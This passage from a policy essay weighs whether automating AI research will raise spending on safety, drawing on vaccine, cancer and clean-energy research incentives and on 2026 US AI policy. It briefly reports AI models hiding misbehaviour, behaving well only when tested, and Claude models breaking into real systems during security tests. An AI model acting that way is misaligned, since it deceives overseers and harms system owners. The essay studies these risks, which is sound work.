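Safety's share of the budget can therefore rise while safety research falls further behind capabilities research. In the third row, the share rises from 17 to 22 percent, but capabilities research still grows faster. Safety research keeps pace only in the last row, where the company insists on a fixed amount of it for each unit of capabilities research, whatever the cost.

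Companies in a close race probably treat capabilities and safety as substitutes, while cautious business customers push them towards treating the two as complements. Amodei's proposal that governments block models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety would push in the same direction. A strict version of that rule would put every company in the last row of the table, where the relative price of safety research no longer affects how much of it gets done. An elasticity of 0.5 matches the bottleneck Benjamin Jones found between tasks in a typical research field, but his finding is about how research gets done and is little evidence of what companies want to buy.

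### Which is easier to automate?

The fourfold and twofold figures are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. Chan and colleagues give one reason to expect capabilities research to get cheaper faster than safety research: safety is harder to measure. An engineer can check whether a model writes better code by running the code, but a model that hides its misbehaviour could make a failed safety method look successful. AI agents do best on research that a computer can score, so a field with fewer good scores would gain less from them.

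But progress in much safety research can be scored. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on this kind of research in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They took ten known failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, flattery of the user and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time. It searched the literature, proposed a training method and data, trained a model for about half an hour on a single GPU, checked the benchmark scores and tried again.

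The best of the agents' methods significantly reduced all ten failures and largely preserved the models' general ability. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas did not help.

To check whether the agents had only learned to pass the tests, Chen and colleagues tried the methods on a benchmark the agents had not used, on longer conversations in which an automated auditor probed the model, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over. The comparison with people is less convincing, because eight hours is a short time to invent and test a training method. An agent benefits from being able to repeat a half-hour experiment many times, but a researcher with a few weeks would partly overcome that advantage.

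Researchers have also tested agents on finding problems rather than fixing them. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken et al., 2025) tested an agent on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to have a hidden flaw. An agent working alone found the flaw in 13 percent of its attempts. When a second agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the rate rose to 42 percent. This is encouraging because running many copies is cheap, but these success rates can be calculated only when the flaw is already known.

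Many important questions in safety research have no answer key, such as how people can supervise a system on tasks too difficult for them to judge, or how to get a model to report what it knows when a false answer would look just as good. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automated researchers can be dangerous on such questions because people would not notice their mistakes. An automated researcher with bad aims of its own would be worse, since its errors might all be biased in the same direction.

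Experiments with an artificial answer key may still allow progress on the first of these questions. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) mentions an earlier project in which Claude looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. The weak model stands in for a human supervisor, and the experimenters can measure how much the strong model learns. It is uncertain whether a method that works between two language models would also work when a person supervises a system far more capable than any person.

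A problem can also go unfixed after it has been identified. Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier reports on its models. Presumably it would have fixed them if it had a reliable way to measure them and a method for reducing them.

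So the main division is within safety research. Deception, jailbreaks and privacy breaches have benchmarks, and they also embarrass companies and put off customers today. Research on power-seeking has few benchmarks and, according to Delaney and colleagues' review, offered companies little profit. If benchmarks and commercial incentives generally coincide in this way, the safety research that automation makes cheapest will be the research companies already had the strongest reasons to do.

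### The case that cheap AI labour favours safety

Human safety researchers take years to train, but a developer that uses automated research labour can move computing power to safety work within days if a worrying test result persuades it that safety matters more than it thought. Anthropic was spending $19.5 billion a year on research in early 2026. Moving 1% of that to safety would provide $195 million a year, about three times the two outside grant programmes combined.

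Safety research may also depend more on labour than capabilities research does. Chen and colleagues say that researchers' time still limits work on the failures they studied. Their experiments were small, with training runs of half an hour. Epoch AI's test of capabilities research gave each agent 3,000 hours of GPU time, enough for 6,000 such runs. Automation that made thought cheap would greatly lower the cost of research that needs many hours of thought and little computing.

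Greenblatt's formula, which gives labour a weight of 0.55, provides an estimate of this effect's size. If AI makes research labour ten times cheaper and the price of computing stays the same, capabilities research becomes about 3.5 times cheaper (10 to the power of 0.55). If labour had a weight of 0.8 in safety research, safety research would become 6.3 times cheaper. With an elasticity of 2, the ratio of safety to capabilities spending would then rise by nearly 80 percent, the reverse of the earlier example. The 0.8 is a guess, and it would be too high for safety work that requires training large models.

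Better AI systems may also do safety work that people can't. Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave detailed logs, that companies can monitor them continuously, which no human employee would accept, and that automated tools could do some of the monitoring. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones.

The weakest step in this argument is that somebody has to choose to move computing power to safety. It is just as easy to move away from safety, and OpenAI's Superalignment team found that a promise from the company's leaders did not secure it. Automation by itself also does not raise the fraction of safety's value that a developer keeps. Chan and colleagues note that when AI takes over routine work, researchers could use the saved hours to check results or to advance capabilities further.

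Faster research also requires more safety checking. Chan and colleagues call the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap". Automated researchers produce more code and experiments per hour than people do, and each decision may matter more if progress is faster. A company with fewer human researchers also has fewer people who understand its systems well enough to notice a mistake. Part of any growth in safety research would go to keeping this gap from widening.

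Safety research may be limited more by time than by labour. Lifland does not expect anyone to work out within a year or two how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI's help, and he calls the companies' plans for such help "nebulous". He wants governments to pause AI research and seek an international agreement, because he thinks safety needs many years and America's lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. They disagree partly about how much of the safety problem resembles Chen and colleagues' ten benchmarks. If most of it does, thousands of agents could compensate for a delay being short, but if most of it needs slow human judgement, extra agents would mainly produce more work for the few people able to judge it.

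### What outsiders could track

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what effects this has had. They suggest that outside groups start with the number of researchers at each developer and how it divides its computing, because public sources such as LinkedIn profiles and spending figures allow rough estimates of both.

Both measures need some adjusting to show the split between capabilities and safety. Chan and colleagues want developers to break headcount down by team, which would separate safety staff from others. But headcount will become less informative as AI systems replace staff, since a safety team of 50 people with a large computing budget may do more than one of 200 without. The computing measure doesn't separate out safety work, because it is broken down by stage, such as pretraining, experiments or running internal agents, and safety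 research can take place at several of those stages. Developers would have to report the computing each team uses, which they already have to track for planning.

A staff survey might be the cheapest way to learn about the relative price of safety and capabilities research. Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers how much faster AI makes them and comparing the answers across teams, such as safety and pretraining. If the pretraining team reported working four times as fast and the safety team twice as fast, that would match the example in the table. People tend to exaggerate these gains, but the ratio is still right if both teams exaggerate by the same proportion.

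Companies could check the answers with experiments that compare people, AI systems and mixed teams on capabilities and safety tasks. These experiments would cost much more, and would first require more tests for safety research, since most existing tests cover software engineering.

Rising automation could also go unnoticed in its most important phase. If setting the direction of AI research were the last bottleneck, automating it would barely change the measures, even if progress then sped up enormously. Companies would collect most of the numbers themselves, and might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that outside organisations run some of the surveys, and that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals. These totals would show whether safety's share was rising or falling,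 but not whether a particular company had stopped doing safety research altogether.

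## What has moved research money towards public goods before?

Governments have steered private research towards neglected problems before, mostly in medicine and energy. The most useful studies compare fields that a policy affected with similar fields that it did not. This comparison shows whether research shifted towards the affected fields or only grew at the same rate as elsewhere.

### A bigger market for vaccines

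The US government adopted three policies between 1986 and 1993 to get more people vaccinated. It shielded makers of certain childhood vaccines from lawsuits by setting up a fund to compensate people harmed by the vaccines. It recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants. Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, began to pay for flu vaccination. None of these policies was meant to affect research, but each made a better vaccine more profitable.

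Finkelstein, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), compared clinical trials of vaccines against the six affected diseases with trials for 26 other diseases between 1983 and 1999. The affected diseases had each averaged about 0.5 new trials a year. After the policies, each gained another 1.2 to 1.3 a year relative to the 26 other diseases. The increase began about a year after each policy and lasted through the end of the data. Trials for the other diseases kept rising, so companies do not seem to have moved money away from them.

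Finkelstein also calculated that companies spent about 6 cents on research for each extra dollar of expected sales. She estimated that the hepatitis B and flu policies added $518 million and $98 million a year to expected sales, or $308 million on average. Each new trial represented about $16 million of spending, so the 1.2 extra trials a year cost about $19 million.

The rise in trials lasted, so Finkelstein thinks companies were developing vaccines they would not otherwise have developed, rather than starting planned trials sooner. But she found no clear effect on patents or animal testing, so the policies may have done little for more basic research. For most of the diseases, she judged that the extra research only helped companies take sales from each other. In one case, though, the new vaccines did more good than the extra vaccination the policy was meant to achieve.

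China later tried a similar approach with drugs in general, offering insurance coverage in return for large price cuts. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found that this led to 0.56 more trials per disease per year, compared with vaccines, which the policy did not cover.

### Diseases too rare or too slow to pay

The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 was meant to encourage American companies to develop drugs for rare diseases, now defined as those affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. The law gave companies a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials, which Congress cut to a quarter starting in 2018. It also barred regulators for seven years from approving a competitor's version of the same drug for the same disease. In *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2008), Wesley Yin found a lasting rise in new trials for the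 more common of these rare diseases, but only a temporary one for the rarest. A tax credit does little to encourage research when a drug would have very few customers. Some companies also qualified by dividing a common disease into rare subtypes and developing a drug for one of them.

Other research has plenty of customers but takes too long. Companies testing a cancer drug usually have to show that it helps patients live longer. One trial for advanced prostate cancer took 3 years, while one for early prostate cancer took 18, because most of those patients survive for years anyway. Patents last 20 years and companies usually file them before trials begin, so a slow trial leaves little time to recover the cost of the research.

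*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival rates. The registry listed 17,679 trials for cancers that had come back after treatment and about 500 for preventing cancer. When the five-year survival rate for a type and stage of cancer was 10 percentage points higher, there were about 9 percent fewer trials.

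This might only mean that scientists had fewer good ideas for early cancers. To check, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemia and lymphoma, for which regulators accept blood counts and similar measures as evidence that a drug works, so companies don't have to wait to see how long patients live. Blood cancers had 112 percent more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and they did not have fewer trials when patients survived longer. Blood cancers that kill quickly had about as many trials as other deadly cancers, so blood cancers are probably not just easier to study.

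Public funders were more willing to wait. Nearly all trials that lasted over 20 years and had a known funder received public money. Regulators had approved only six drugs for preventing cancer, and all six relied on either publicly funded trials or an early measure like blood counts. Budish and colleagues estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the delays.

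### Energy prices and clean technology

High energy prices reward inventions that save energy. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to measure how inventors responded. Popp measured each energy technology's share of all patents so that a general rise in patenting would not look like a shift towards energy (Popp, 1999, draft). In the published version, a 10 percent rise in energy prices eventually raised that share by about 3.5 percent. But patenting in most of these technologies peaked in the late 1970s, while energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this to inventors having already used up some of the best ideas.

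Ley, Stucki and Woerter studied industries in 18 OECD countries over 30 years. When energy prices over the previous five years were 10 percent higher, green patents rose by 3.4 percent and their ratio to other patents rose by 4.8 percent. These figures imply that other patents fell by about 1.3 percent, so some of the added green research may have replaced other research.

Dugoua and Gerarden (2023), in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, traced about 873,000 energy inventors through their patents. Only 4 percent of clean inventions came from people who had previously worked on fossil fuels or fuel efficiency but not on clean energy. When natural gas cost 10 percent more, inventors already working on clean energy produced about 5 percent more clean inventions. They estimate that a price rise equivalent to a carbon tax of $51 a ton would raise clean patenting by about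 a quarter, mostly through these existing inventors.

The best-known theory of how policy can redirect research is *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hemous, 2012). In this model, researchers choose between improving clean and dirty technology, and each improvement builds on earlier ones in the same field. Leaving aside the effect of the current year's research, the payoffs compare as follows:

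payoff to clean research ÷ payoff to dirty research = (clean technology ÷ dirty technology)^((1 − α) × (ε − 1))

Suppose machines make up a third of production costs, the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty energy is 3, and clean technology is half as advanced as dirty technology. Clean research then pays about 40 percent as much as dirty research, so researchers keep improving dirty technology and the gap widens. A subsidy for clean research can reverse this, and if clean and dirty energy are close enough substitutes, the government can end the subsidy once clean technology has caught up. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend combining research subsidies with a carbon tax, because using the tax alone to redirect research would make it needlessly high.

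If ε is below 1, the result reverses. With ε at 0.5, research on the lagging technology pays about 26 percent more, because production needs both technologies.

### Public research that draws in private money

Governments can also pay for the neglected research directly, though companies may then do less of their own. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the medical grants study described above, tested this using quirks in how the National Institutes of Health ranks grant applications. These quirks give some research areas more money for reasons unrelated to their promise. The extra money led to a net gain in private patents, so companies built on the public research.

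In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen found that when government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 percent, companies' own research spending rose by about 5 percent. Companies also hired more research staff, so the increase was not all higher pay. The estimates use data on industries across the OECD and on French companies, and rely on changes in defence budgets, which mostly reflect politics and military threats.

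### Which instruments need a measurable result?

The main policy instruments differ in who picks the projects and in what somebody has to measure.

| Instrument | Who picks the projects | What somebody has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | The funder | Nothing in advance, but experts must judge proposals |
| Tax credits | Companies | Spending that counts as research |
| Prizes and purchase commitments | Companies | A result defined beforehand |
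| Liability | Companies | Harm, and who caused it |
| Taxes on harm, such as a carbon tax | Companies | Harm as it happens |
| Required testing | Companies, guided by the test | Performance on the test |

A general tax credit is easy to run because the government doesn't have to decide which research matters, but for the same reason it doesn't steer research towards public goods. Companies usually spend it on the projects that were already closest to making a profit. The orphan drug credit did steer research, but only because Congress limited it to certain diseases.

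Gibson reports that OECD governments have nevertheless moved towards tax incentives, which grew from 6 percent of their support for research in 2000 to 18 percent in 2024. In 2024, governments directed 68 percent of their research budgets to particular goals, such as health, defence or energy, but only 55.6 percent of their total support when tax incentives are included.

Prizes and purchase commitments reward success however a company achieves it, but the funder has to describe success precisely enough to write a contract. That is possible for a vaccine against a known disease but much harder for basic research, where nobody knows what the result will look like. Governments therefore mostly pay for basic research through grants.

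Combining policy instruments often works better than using one. In energy, ITIF's *What Do We Know About Environmental Innovation* (2019) concludes that correcting prices is not enough, and that clear performance standards and direct research support also matter.

### How far this applies to AI safety

AI developers, like vaccine makers, keep only a share of the value of work that protects the public. If governments increased that share, developers would probably do more of the work. A trusted early test would probably help too. The blood-cancer result suggests that a reliable test for hidden aims in a model could attract private research that now looks too slow or uncertain to be profitable.

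Blood counts worked as an early measure because they track survival closely. Other measures have failed badly. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign, so in the 1980s doctors gave some patients drugs to suppress them, until a large trial found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. A safety test could fail similarly if a model learned to behave well only when tested. A prize for passing that test would then pay companies to hide the problem.

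The number of developers matters too. Vaccine makers sell to governments and insurers, so a larger public market directly raises their sales, but the main users of a new method for aligning advanced models would be the few companies that build them. A purchase commitment would therefore better suit tools that governments could use themselves, such as software for checking models before buying them. At Finkelstein's rate of 6 cents per dollar, a promise to buy $1 billion of such tools a year would draw in about $60 million of research, roughly as much as the two outside grant programmes described above, though the rate for software could be very different. Having few developers also lets a regulator inspect each one much more closely than it could if there were thousands.

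Speed is a bigger problem. Finkelstein found that vaccine approvals rose only after a policy had been in place for at least seven years. Leading AI companies release new models every few months, so a prize announced today might reward work on systems that are obsolete by the time anyone wins it. But AI researchers can probably change direction faster than energy inventors, since capabilities and safety work share many skills and much of their equipment.

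Liability would make developers pay for more of the harm their systems cause. This works only if a court can trace the harm and the developer can afford to pay, and neither is likely in a worldwide catastrophe. The vaccine evidence shows that liability can also discourage useful research. After the compensation fund protected manufacturers, new trials rose from 0.5 a year in 1983–86 to 2.25 a year in 1996–99 for whooping cough vaccines, and from 0.25 to 2.75 for diphtheria and tetanus vaccines. Trials for polio and measles vaccines hardly changed.

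The theory of clean technology fits AI less neatly. Clean energy can replace dirty energy, but a safe model still has to be capable. If customers insist on both, safety and capabilities are complements, and a company gains more from safety research as safety falls behind. This depends on customers noticing that safety has fallen behind. Otherwise the company can keep selling the more capable model.

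Grants are the best way to fund research on questions that have no test yet, such as how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors. But much of this work needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, which academics usually lack. A grant programme for AI safety would therefore have to arrange access to both as well as pay salaries.

### What governments are doing now

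On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up the message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

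The companies agreed that by the end of December each would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

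None of these commitments requires any research. Routine monitoring of a model would not count as R&D under the OECD's definition, because it does not aim at new knowledge. But if the auditors found the same weakness at several companies, customers and insurers might demand a solution, which would give developers a reason to research one. This would work much better if the auditors published their findings. The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

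Government testing is also voluntary. An executive order in June asked developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The administration has reviewed its framework for evaluating models with several large developers but has not published it. Critics quoted in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) warn that this could give those companies a head start. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass, but a test that most researchers can't see will not draw them towards the problems it measures.

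Public AI safety institutes have small budgets. Britain gave its institute an initial £100 million in 2023. In 2024, Canada promised its own C$50 million over five years, and the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American one. These are early figures, and budgets have since changed. At its early-2026 rate, Anthropic spends £100 million on research in less than three days and $10 million in under five hours. Much of the institutes' money goes to testing models, which is not always research.

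### Would companies just relabel their research?

A government could instead require each developer to spend a minimum share of its research budget on safety, but companies could meet the target by renaming work they already do. If the law required 20 percent and a company spent 5 percent, the company could reclassify its work on making models follow instructions, which is arguably safety research, and comply without running any new experiments.

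Companies have relabeled other spending as research to get tax cuts. From 2008, China taxed certain firms' profits at 15 percent instead of 25 if they spent more than a set share of sales on research. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu and colleagues (2021) used tax records to study firms that reported just enough to qualify. They estimated that about a quarter of the reported research was relabeled spending. Genuine research spending still rose, so a spending rule can work even if companies partly evade it.

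Relabelling would probably be a bigger problem in AI safety, because the line between safety and capabilities is much less clear than the line between research and office costs. A narrower rule would help, such as one that counts only computing used on problems from a published list, or only money given to outside researchers. Either rule would leave out some good safety work, and companies would lobby over what goes on the list. An external auditor with access to computing records could check whether the experiments took place, but would still have to judge whether an experiment that made a model both safer and easier to sell belonged in the safety budget.
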